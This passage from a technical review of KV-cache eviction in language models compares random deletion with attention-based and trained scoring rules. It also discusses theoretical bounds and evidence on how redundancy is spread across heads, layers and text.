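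The scored rules gained roughly in proportion to how much of the prompt they had been losing. Across four settings, a single head kept 11% to 22% of the prompt under SnapKV, which gained the most, and 26% to 67% under R-KV, which gained almost nothing. Most of the apparent difference between these scores therefore came from how much of the prompt they happened to keep.

With the prompt protected, none of these three rules beat Random Attention in any of the 27 results. TriAttention already protects the prompt, and its 20 differences from Random Attention range from −2.8 to +2.9 points and average zero. These matched comparisons support the main claim better than the 31 wins do. The experiments detected no benefit from the scores in this setting, but they do not prove that the scores are worthless, and Wang and colleagues ran no formal test of equivalence.

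*Hold Onto That Thought*, an earlier study by Liu, Palnitkar and colleagues (2025), seems to contradict this. It found that attention-based rules were by far the best on reasoning models with budgets of 128 to 512 entries. On MATH500 with 256 entries, a distilled DeepSeek model scored 44% with a version of SnapKV adapted to decoding and 9% with StreamingLLM's recency window. It scored only 46% with the full cache, so something other than eviction was also limiting it. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results of random and recency baselines in such studies to losing the prompt from the cache. Their own recency window supports this, scoring 24.6% when the prompt was lost and 84.3% when it was kept. But losing the prompt doesn't explain why the adapted SnapKV did equally well with 128 and 512 entries.

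*Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that keeping the prompt matters. Like random removal, its method computes no score, and it keeps the prompt and a window of the last few thousand tokens. With Qwen3-1.7B and a window of 4,096 tokens, it matched full attention and ran about three times as fast. Without the prompt, longer reasoning soon stopped improving results because the model lost track of the problem.

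### Copies in different heads

Random deletion may work because the cache holds several copies of whatever the model needs. Wang and colleagues tested one kind of duplication, across heads, using the planted-fact experiment from the first section, in which Qwen3-4B had to recall an invented value from a scripted reasoning trace after 15 rounds of eviction. In each test, specified KV heads kept the fact, and all other heads lost it as soon as it became eligible for eviction. The rest of the cache was evicted randomly as usual. The number of heads keeping the fact goes up to eight, the number of KV heads per layer, so "one head" presumably means the same head number in every layer.

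Because the text was scripted, the model could not restate the fact. Only three of the eight heads each carried a usable trace of the fact by itself, and the best two led to the right value in 3% and 1% of trials. Together, the copies in those two heads led to the right value in 60% of trials, far more than the sum of their separate effects.

Retrieval is close to zero for any single head, so Wang and colleagues also used a finer measure, based on the log-probability that the model assigned to the correct value. They called it recall:

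$$R = \frac{\sum_i \left(\mathrm{LP}_i^{\text{kept}} - \mathrm{LP}_i^{\text{del}}\right)}{\sum_i \left(\mathrm{LP}_i^{\text{full}} - \mathrm{LP}_i^{\text{del}}\right)}.$$

Here $\mathrm{LP}_i^{\text{kept}}$ is the log-probability in trace $i$ with the fact in the chosen heads, $\mathrm{LP}_i^{\text{full}}$ with the fact in all heads, and $\mathrm{LP}_i^{\text{del}}$ with the fact in none. $R$ is 0 if the remaining copies give no benefit and 1 if they work as well as all eight. When an answer needed two facts and each was in a different head, recall was 0.31 with both facts present, and 0.10 and 0.16 with only one or the other.

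The copies do not have to be readable passages. When Wang and colleagues distributed the tokens of the fact among the heads so that no head held two neighbouring tokens, recall was 0.75, compared with 0.76 when the heads held the same number of entries in intact sentences. Evidently, one head can use the entry for one digit while another head supplies the next.

Random eviction usually leaves a copy of each token in at least one head of a layer. After 15 rounds, each of eight heads independently still holds a given token with a probability of 0.40, so about three copies survive in a layer on average, and the chance that none does is $0.6^8$, or about 2%. A rule that makes all heads favour the same tokens would remove this protection. In Wang and colleagues' logs for TriAttention, a single head held 13% of the tokens that were 1,000 to 2,000 positions old, and all the heads of a layer together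 held only 20%. With Random Attention, a single head held 19% and all the heads together held 78%.

### Copies in the text

The second kind of duplication is in the text itself. A model solving a long problem often restates intermediate results, and each restatement creates new entries in every head, so a random draw needs to preserve only one of several mentions of a result.

Wang and colleagues tested whether real reasoning depends on duplication across heads or restatement in the text by making every head keep the same random positions, so a token dropped by one head was dropped by all. On MATH500 with Qwen3-4B, accuracy was 87.1% at a budget of 1,024 and 78.8% at 512, compared with 87.4% and 78.9% when each head drew its positions separately. Duplication across heads was therefore unnecessary for these problems. Restatement in the text is the most likely reason, though they inferred this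 and did not count how often the model restated the values it later used.

Here too, keeping contiguous blocks of up to 64 tokens from the trace did not reduce accuracy compared with keeping scattered tokens. Accuracy dropped only with blocks of 256 tokens, when a head could hold just two to four blocks.

The model can do without copies of a value in other heads if the trace restates it, but the survival of a value stated only once depends on those copies. The planted-fact experiment tests the second case, which may be rare in practice, and uses only one small model.

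### Facts stated only once

Neither kind of duplication helps with a fact that appears once and that the model needs much later. In the passcode test from the first section, random eviction left each copy only a 3% chance of surviving until the question. The scored rules differed enormously:

| Rule | Passcode reproduced |
|---|---|
| R-KV | 83.6% |
| VaSE | 34.4% |
| TriAttention | 1.6% |
| SnapKV | 0.4% |
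| Random Attention | 0% |

R-KV probably succeeds because it favours unusual keys, such as those of a passcode. So some scores do identify entries the model could not otherwise replace. That ability made little difference on the benchmarks, where TriAttention was the strongest scored rule and outperformed R-KV on every model. Wang and colleagues infer from this that reasoning traces seldom depend on facts stated only once, but they did not measure how often such facts occur.

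Programming may be an exception. TriAttention's lead with the two larger Qwen models was on LiveCodeBench, and code often defines a name or an interface once and uses it much later. LiveCodeBench prompts are also about six times as long as those in MATH500, and the longest fill up to half the budget, which leaves less room for the trace. Wang and colleagues did not separate these explanations.

### A trained score on competition mathematics

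All four scored rules in that comparison work without training. Gu and colleagues also tested predictors that read hidden states on Qwen3-8B. These were IndexMem++, whose gate learns from the full-cache model's predictions, and the published KVzap and Fast KVzip predictors, which learned from repetition scores. The table gives the fraction removed for a trace of the average full-cache length, 5,258 tokens on MATH500 and 17,845 on AIME 2025.

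| Method | MATH500, 1,024 entries | MATH500, 512 entries | AIME 2025, 2,048 entries | AIME 2025, 1,024 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction removed | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Full cache | 83.2 | 83.2 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| IndexMem++ | 82.4 | 79.4 | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| Random Attention | 86.9 | 78.4 | 38.8 | 22.1 |
| TriAttention | 86.3 | 75.8 | 38.3 | 19.2 |
| KVzap | 79.2 | 54.8 | 44.6 | 18.3 |
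| Fast KVzip | 73.6 | 48.0 | 37.5 | 15.4 |
| R-KV | 81.1 | 60.5 | 22.9 | 12.1 |

On AIME, the gate beats random deletion by 21 points at 2,048 entries and by 23 at 1,024. It also avoids most of the extra output, averaging 18,180 tokens at the larger budget compared with 23,199 for Random Attention. Long outputs directly reduce accuracy here because generation stopped at about 32,768 tokens. TriAttention again ties with random deletion, so Wang and colleagues' result for untrained scores holds at these tighter budgets but does not extend to the trained gate.

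The MATH500 columns are harder to interpret. With 1,024 entries, Random Attention and TriAttention score higher than the full cache, probably because the runs differed. Gu and colleagues let the full-cache model and IndexMem++ generate at most 16,384 tokens on MATH500, while the other two had about twice that, and the prompts and sampling settings also differed. Wang and colleagues measured 93.9% and 95.1% for the full cache with the next smaller and next larger Qwen3 models. If Qwen3-8B would score between them, Random Attention scored several points below its own full-cache baseline, and its lead over the gate with 1,024 entries may not be real. The AIME gap is much more reliable, because the length limits nearly matched and the differences are large.

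Gu and colleagues also compared the gate with a recency window in a repeat of the AIME test at 2,048 entries. The gate scored 59.2%, the window 12.1% and the full cache 65.4%. However, the window kept only the first four tokens of the prompt, so its low score may be due more to losing the question than to losing older reasoning.

### Converting budgets into fractions removed

KVzap's 44.6% in Gu and colleagues' test does not necessarily contradict Jégou and Jeblick's claim that it preserves AIME accuracy, because the two tests removed different amounts of the cache. In Jégou and Jeblick's test, KVzap removed 75% of Qwen3-8B's cache, and accuracy per attempt was 60%, compared with 67% for the full cache. Gu and colleagues' budget of 2,048 entries leaves only 11.5% of a 17,845-token trace. KVzap's traces in their test were longer, averaging 22,019 tokens, so KVzap had removed about 91% of the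 entries by the end of a trace of that length.

A threshold and a fixed budget also differ in when they remove entries. If a threshold removes 75% of entries throughout, a head holds about 500 entries after 2,048 tokens, 2,048 after 8,192 tokens and 4,460 after 17,845. A fixed budget of 2,048 removes nothing until the trace exceeds 2,048 tokens, and becomes stricter than the threshold after 8,192. Long traces, which tend to come from the hardest problems, therefore lose more entries under the fixed budget than under the threshold.

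The KVzap and Fast KVzip runs also gave every head the same fixed budget. KVzap's threshold normally lets some heads keep far more than others, and IndexMem++ used a table of unequal head budgets. It is therefore unclear from this comparison how much of the 15-point gap between the gate and KVzap comes from the scores. The shared eviction rule did not guarantee that the whole prompt would be kept, but neither did IndexMem++.

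These differences probably matter a good deal, because the results for Fast KVzip also differ in a way that the size of the budget cannot explain. With the same model and the same 2,048 entries, Kim, Han and Yun measured 63.1% on AIME 2024, while Gu and colleagues measured 37.5% on AIME 2025. Both the problems and the eviction rules were different. A fair test would run each predictor with its own eviction rule, protect the prompt and compare the methods at equal average cache size.

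Converting cache budgets to the share of entries removed also reconciles Random Attention's results with those of Gu and colleagues. Wang and colleagues allowed 4,096 entries on AIME, which removes about 76% of Qwen3-4B's average full-cache trace, and accuracy fell from 64.2% to 61.0%. Gu and colleagues removed 89%, and accuracy fell from 70.0% to 38.8%. The models and problem sets are not identical, but random deletion seems to go from nearly harmless to very harmful between these two points.

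### Where the choice of entries matters

In long reasoning with the prompt protected, the choice of which entries to remove matters little until about three-quarters of the cache is gone. Beyond that, too few copies of the same information remain for random removal to preserve it reliably, and a good score can help. *AvoKV-E* (2026), which proposes another untrained score for long reasoning, reports its largest gains at the tightest budgets. Those gains are over other scored policies, and Wang and colleagues' evidence suggests that beating such policies is not enough to show that a score beats random removal.

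In long-document tasks, most of the cache is prompt, so protecting all of it would leave nothing to evict. *Protection Is (Nearly) All You Need* (Garcia, 2026) therefore protected only the beginning and end of the prompt, which contain the instructions and the question. It tested Qwen2.5-3B on LongBench questions cut to at most 1,920 tokens, with 256 positions kept. Without protection, no policy scored above 0.038 on word overlap with the right answer, compared with 0.315 when nothing was evicted. With protection, random deletion reached 0.250 and policies that score entries reached 0.282 to 0.290. Protection accounts for most of the recovery, but here scoring entries clearly beats deleting them at random.

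The advantage grows when the answer depends on one exact string. Kumar and Mishra (2026), in *PAGE*, tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on a RULER task with four similar needles in 4,000 tokens. Randomly deleting a quarter of the tokens lowered accuracy from 82.7% to 17.3%, and deleting half lowered it to 3.3%. Deleting half according to SnapKV's scores left accuracy at 83.3%.

Their procedure deletes a token from every head at once, so no copies remain in other heads, and the filler text does not restate the needle. If a quarter of the tokens are deleted, a seven-token answer would survive intact with probability $0.75^7$, or about 13%, which is close to what they measured. Random deletion also did poorly at 64,000 tokens, even with the ends of the prompt protected. In Garcia's needle test with Qwen3-4B, it recovered only 14.9% of the full-cache score with 8,192 positions kept.

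## What removable entries show about redundancy inside attention

Deleting entries can show that a model works without them, but not why. Part of the reason is that nearly all of the cache is redundant in the information-theoretic sense. A token from a vocabulary of about 128,000 carries at most $\log_2 128{,}000 \approx 17$ bits of information, while its entries in Llama-3.1-8B take up 131,072 bytes, or about a million bits. The cache for 124,000 tokens fills 16.3 GB, but the tokens themselves would fit in about 0.26 MB. The model computes every entry from the tokens, so anyone who keeps the text can rebuild the cache exactly.

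Being able to rebuild the cache does not make its entries redundant for the model, because rebuilding repeats the computation that the cache exists to avoid, and a query cannot rerun the prefill. An entry is redundant for the model only if later queries get nearly the same attention output from the remaining entries.

### Lower bounds on the size of the cache

Haris and Onak (2025) proved in *Compression Barriers in Autoregressive Transformers* that no algorithm can approximate attention in general with memory that grows more slowly than the text. Their theorem covers algorithms that read keys and values one at a time and then estimate the attention output for a new query. Every number in the output must be correct to within a constant factor, with probability at least 0.9. For $n$ tokens and $d$-dimensional vectors, the algorithm needs on the order of $nd$ bits if $d$ is at least a constant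 multiple of $\log n$.

The proof uses the cache as a lookup table. Alice has a table of arbitrary bits with $n$ rows and $d$ columns. She gives the algorithm $n$ entries, with the rows as values and nearly orthogonal vectors as keys. She then sends the algorithm's memory to Bob, who wants one bit from row $i$. Bob enters a query in the direction of key $i$, scaled up so that the softmax puts almost all its weight on that entry. With 10,000 rows, the scaling in the proof gives the right entry a weight of at least 0.9999, so the output is almost exactly row $i$. Bob can recover any bit this way, and a classic result in communication complexity shows that Alice's message must therefore contain on the order of $nd$ bits.

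The theorem is consistent with the deletion experiments. It concerns how memory grows with the length of the text, up to a constant factor, and a method that always removes three-quarters of the cache still needs memory proportional to that length. The proof's worst case also cannot occur in a language model's cache, because Alice's table holds $d$ independent bits per token, which would be 128 for one head of Llama-3.1-8B, while a real token supplies at most 17. However, Haris and Onak do show that sparse attention alone does not make sublinear memory possible.

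Weaker requirements allow much smaller caches. *Towards Tight Bounds for Streaming Attention* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) assumes that no key or query is longer than $r$ and allows an error proportional to the combined size of all the stored values. The memory needed then grows roughly as $e^{r^2}/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ sets the allowed error. The paper also proves a nearly matching lower bound for a range of settings. $r^2$ limits how high any attention score can be. At $r^2 = 4$, the factor $e^{r^2}$ is about 55, however long the text. At $r^2 = 11.5$, it is about 100,000, so the guarantee saves nothing on a text of 100,000 tokens. Memory can therefore stay small when attention cannot peak sharply on a few tokens, but looking up one passcode among thousands requires such a peak.

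*WildCat* (2026) tested the assumptions behind its compression guarantees on Qwen2.5-7B and concluded that a cache of nearly constant size could approximate attention for that model and task. This result is hard to extend to lists of near-identical records, where the learned gate IndexMem++ lost far more accuracy on the longer text.

### Redundancy depends on the queries

In *The risk of KV cache compression* (2026), Haverbeck, Posada-Moreno and colleagues derive how well any method can do when it knows which queries will come, and when it doesn't. They describe each entry by its effect on the head's output, across all the queries that might arrive, when its share of the weight changes. These descriptions have a covariance matrix with eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$. If the queries concentrate on a few needles, a few eigenvalues dominate. If they may ask about any of a long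 list of unrelated records, many eigenvalues are large. For a budget of $K$ entries, the best guaranteed squared errors are, up to constant factors,

$$\text{queries known: } \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j>K/3}\lambda_j, \qquad \text{queries unknown: } \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j}\lambda_j .$$

Suppose $K$ is 300, and the cache has 100 eigenvalues of 1 and 900 of 0.01. Without knowledge of the queries, the error is about 109/300, or 0.36. With that knowledge, a method can preserve the 100 largest directions exactly, which reduces the error to 9/300, or 0.03.

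When attention can pick out single tokens, no method that ignores the queries can guarantee a better rate than random sampling. Haverbeck and colleagues construct contexts only twice as long as the budget in which a method that knows the queries makes no error. Any method without that knowledge does badly on some set of queries, so no single compressed cache works well for all of them.

These are worst-case guarantees, so a predictor that reads hidden states can still beat random removal on ordinary text. But its advantage must come from regularities in later queries that it learned from its training text, so labeling an entry unused is partly a prediction about those queries.

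Their experiment is too small to test the theory. They tested Qwen3-32B on 108 very long multiple-choice questions and let each head keep about 5% of the entries. The full cache scored 37.0% and random sampling 34.3%, a difference of three questions. A method that clusters similar entries scored 35.2% or 37.0%, depending on how many features it used. The standard errors were about 4.6 points.

### What the upper layers need from earlier tokens

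Interventions inside the model can show where it needs earlier tokens. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, changed the hidden states of all tokens except the current one, from a chosen layer upwards, without any retraining. They made four kinds of change:

- *Freezing* copied each earlier token's hidden state at layer $k$ to all the layers above.
- *Noise* replaced the hidden states at layer $k$ with random or shuffled vectors of the same length.
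- *Swapping* replaced the hidden state of a word such as "Italy" with that of "France" from another prompt.
- *Skipping* removed the attention step from all layers above $k$.

Researchers tested four models of 6 to 7 billion parameters, and the three used for text tasks each had 32 layers. When asked for the capital of a country, these models did as well as usual if freezing began about halfway up. They tolerated noise in roughly the top 30% of the layers. When the researchers replaced "Italy" with "France" in the lower two-thirds of a model, it answered "Paris", but after a replacement in the top third it still answered "Rome". By that depth, the last token had apparently taken in the information it needed.

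If a model tolerates freezing, the usual cache entries in its upper layers are redundant, because those layers can still read earlier tokens through keys and values computed from a single mid-depth hidden state per token. In a model with the shape of Llama-3.1-8B, that hidden state has 4,096 numbers, while the entries it would replace in the top 16 layers have 32,768 per token. Tolerance to noise, by contrast, suggests that the upper layers hardly need the earlier tokens at all.

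The results were less clear on other tasks. On single-digit arithmetic, the maths model Llemma-7B tolerated freezing in the upper half of its layers but noise only in the top 10%. Skipping attention reduced its accuracy to chance. On SQuAD, Mistral-7B matched its normal accuracy only when freezing began after layer 30 of 32, while Llama2-7B matched its own when freezing began at about layer 20. On news summaries, noise clearly hurt two of the three models.

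All four models are from 2024 or earlier, and most of the answers were very short. A model that answers "Rome" needs one fact, which can reach the last token before the upper layers. Long reasoning needs new information at many steps, so these results do not show that it can do without upper-layer entries. The interventions also changed every earlier token at once, so they cannot show which individual entries are removable.

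### How later tokens absorb earlier ones

Attention creates redundancy by copying information between tokens. Suppose a text reads "The Lisbon office closed in May. It had forty staff." In an early layer, the token "It" attends to "office" and adds part of that token's value to its own hidden state. The next layer computes the key and value for "It" from this updated state, so they carry information about the office. A later query can then retrieve information about the office from the entry for "It", even if the entry for "office" is gone.

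Each layer can pass information further along the sequence. If every layer could look back only 128 tokens, 32 layers could still carry a fact forward about 4,000 tokens. Gu and colleagues cite this to explain how models with windowed attention can use text from outside the window. They add that the copying is incomplete, since the original entries may hold the only copy of an isolated fact such as a password. Nothing in the text after such a fact leads later tokens to attend to it.

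*Back from the Future* (Gould and van den Hengel, 2026) proposes an eviction rule based on the idea that later text can make an earlier token unnecessary. The method reruns the model with the attention mask reversed, so that each position can attend only to the cached keys and values of later positions, and computes the probability of the token at that position. It evicts the token's entries if that probability is high. The paper reports that the rule matches or beats the accuracy of other untrained rules on several benchmarks.

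This is only indirect evidence that later entries duplicate earlier ones. A token can be predictable from later text because later entries contain a copy of it, or because language is regular, as when "Los" is easy to predict from the "Angeles" that follows. The rule also favours recent tokens, which have little text after them to predict them from, so part of its success may come from recency.

### Copies across heads

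*Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) measured duplication between heads directly. It recorded the queries, keys and values that several models computed for about 30,000 tokens of web text, then used linear regression to predict one head's vectors from those of other heads. Regression on the five best reference heads explained an average of 76% of the variance in Llama-3.1-8B's keys. In three-quarters of head pairs, one head explained more than half of the variance in the other's keys.

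The heads of a layer all read the same hidden state, but that alone doesn't make them overlap. Two heads can project it onto entirely different directions, and in an untrained model one head explains less than 5% of another's variance on average. In OLMo-2, whose training checkpoints are public, the overlap between heads in a layer grows throughout training, fastest for keys, more slowly for queries and hardly at all for values. Several heads thus learn similar ways to address a token but retrieve different content from it.

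The paper then tested storing only half of the heads and rebuilding the others with the fitted linear maps. Average accuracy on five benchmarks fell by 4.5 points for Falcon3-10B, 5.5 for Qwen3-32B and 9.9 for Llama-3.1-8B. Rebuilding keys did much less harm than rebuilding values, as expected from the overlap. KVzip removed half of Llama-3.1-8B's entries on RULER with a loss of 0.2 points. The benchmarks differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that linear copies between heads are not the main reason so many entries can be removed.

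A model of duplication also has to account for what else remains in the cache. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking KV Cache Eviction via a Unified Information-Theoretic Objective*, treat the retained entries as a communication channel from future queries to the head's output. In a simplified version, its capacity in bits is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\det\Big(I + \sum_{i} w_i\,u_i u_i^{\top}\Big),$$

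where $u_i$ is the direction in which entry $i$ pushes the output and $w_i$ its importance. Take entries with $w_i = 3$ and $u_i$ of length 1. One entry gives 1 bit. A second at right angles to it raises the total to 2 bits, while a second in the same direction raises it only to 1.4. The formula assumes that the output is linear in the query and that the queries and noise are Gaussian, so it leaves out the softmax. Yang and colleagues adopt these assumptions only to make the mathematics tractable.

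The eviction method CapKV scores all entries in one step with an approximation of this formula. If 100 entries point in the same direction, each scores about 0.01, compared with 0.75 for an entry whose direction no other entry shares. Under a strict budget, CapKV could therefore delete all 100 copies. Scores based on the deletion formula have the same problem.

### What evicted entries would have contributed

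Gu and colleagues found that the entries evicted by their gate would have received a total weight of about 0.2 from later queries, whereas unread entries would receive almost none.

If the figure applies when three-quarters of the cache is removed, an average evicted entry would receive about a twelfth of the attention weight of an average retained one. The gate clearly evicts entries that receive less attention. But the retained entries include the attention sinks, which add little content. If the sinks took 60% of the weight, the evicted entries would account for half of the rest.

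Gu and colleagues then tried to restore the evicted entries' contribution by grouping them by content and replacing each group with one averaged key and one averaged value. They added the logarithm of the group's size to the average's attention score so that it would represent the whole group. For example, an average of 50 entries gets a bonus of $\ln 50 \approx 3.9$, which multiplies its weight by 50 before the softmax normalises it. In most layers, the output from these averages had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.96 with the output of the evicted entries, where 1 means the same direction. Memories that summarised the entries in a separate network, outside the softmax, reached only −0.09 to 0.44.

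The evicted entries must therefore be largely interchangeable with one another, at least for the queries in the test. Showing that the retained entries duplicate them would also require comparing the two sets' outputs.

Restoring the averages improved accuracy only modestly. Gu and colleagues used 64 entries for averages while keeping the total number of entries the same. Qwen3-0.6B improved from 48% to 52% on MATH500 with 512 entries, and Qwen3-8B improved from 76.7 to 77.2 on RULER at 8,000 tokens with 2,048 entries. An average can preserve the general direction of a long chain of reasoning, but not the exact digits in a single record.

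### Which heads keep long-range entries

SP-KV trains a gate together with the model, and the share of tokens the gate keeps varies widely between KV heads. Szilvasy and colleagues tracked 190 of these heads in the 8.1-billion-parameter model. Once the gates settled, some heads kept almost nothing beyond the local window, while the densest kept 84% of tokens. The median head kept 33%, and half of the heads kept between 18% and 47%. The gates removed far more entries in early experiments without grouped-query attention, and Szilvasy and colleagues attribute this to greater redundancy between keys.

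They also tested whether these patterns could guide model design. In a smaller model with 63 KV heads, they let only 18 heads attend to the whole text and restricted the others to a local window. "Coverage" in the table is the share of entries kept by SP-KV that belonged to the 18 chosen heads.

| Heads with long-range attention | Coverage | Increase in next-token loss |
|---|---|---|
| Every fourth layer, starting with the first | 8.3% | 0.396% |
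| Every fourth layer, starting with the fourth | 45.7% | 0.222% |
| 18 random heads | 34.3% | 0.426% |
| 18 heads with the most kept entries | 68.4% | 0.161% |
| All heads, with SP-KV gates | 100% | 0.074% |

The heads that SP-KV had used most were the best fixed choice. Moving the same layer pattern by three layers nearly halved the loss increase, so long-range attention is needed mainly in particular layers. Coverage doesn't fully explain the loss, because random heads had four times the coverage of the first layout but a slightly higher loss.

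Even the worst layout raised the loss by less than half a percent. Most words in ordinary text can be predicted from the preceding sentences, so next-token loss is not very sensitive to what long-range entries contribute. The gated model did better than any fixed choice of heads with about the same number of entries, which suggests that even a head with an important long-range role stores many tokens it doesn't need.

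### Unread, duplicated or stored in case

No single explanation fits all these results. The evidence that some entries go unread is strongest for whole heads and layers. Some SP-KV heads keep almost no long-range entries, and the older models could recall a capital city even with noise in their upper layers. This evidence is limited, because the SP-KV heads had adapted during training and recalling a capital city is easy. Across the whole cache, evicted entries received a fifth of the attention weight, so non-use can't fully explain why they could be removed.

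Duplication has more direct support. The planted-fact probe showed that copies in several heads combine to support one answer. Freezing showed that the upper layers can often work from mid-depth states, and averaged entries nearly reproduced the output of the many entries they replaced. The evidence from keys is weaker, because similar keys in different heads can lead to different values. Copies are also often approximate, which makes them useless when the answer is an exact string.

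Other entries may be there in case a later query needs them. A transformer writes an entry for every token in every head, and ordinary training does not penalize storage, so an entry that helps with one text in ten thousand is worth keeping. The near-identical records fit this description. When the IndexMem++ gate removed three-quarters of the cache from a long text, accuracy on those records collapsed, so some of the evicted entries held information that the model could not get elsewhere. The passcodes that random eviction lost in long reasoning traces also fit this description.

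It is less clear that models store surplus entries because training doesn't penalize storage. Dynamic Memory Sparsification does penalize it, and the models it retrained worked with a quarter of their entries, which suggests that they had been storing more than they needed. But SP-KV has no storage penalty, and most of its gates closed anyway. In a model of about a billion parameters trained with gates from the start, only 15.8% stayed open, about ten points fewer than when the gates were added late in training, and next-token loss was nearly the same. Training the same model with several storage penalties, and testing each version on rare lookups as well as next-token loss, would help show whether the extra entries are unnecessary or are kept for rare lookups.

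The balance also seems to change with the fraction removed. At 8,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B still found almost all of the near-identical records after the gate had removed half the cache, so the deleted entries were mostly unread or duplicated, as far as this task can measure. At 16,000 tokens, removing half clearly hurt performance. The fraction of the cache that eviction can remove before it deletes unique information therefore depends on how many distinct facts the text contains.
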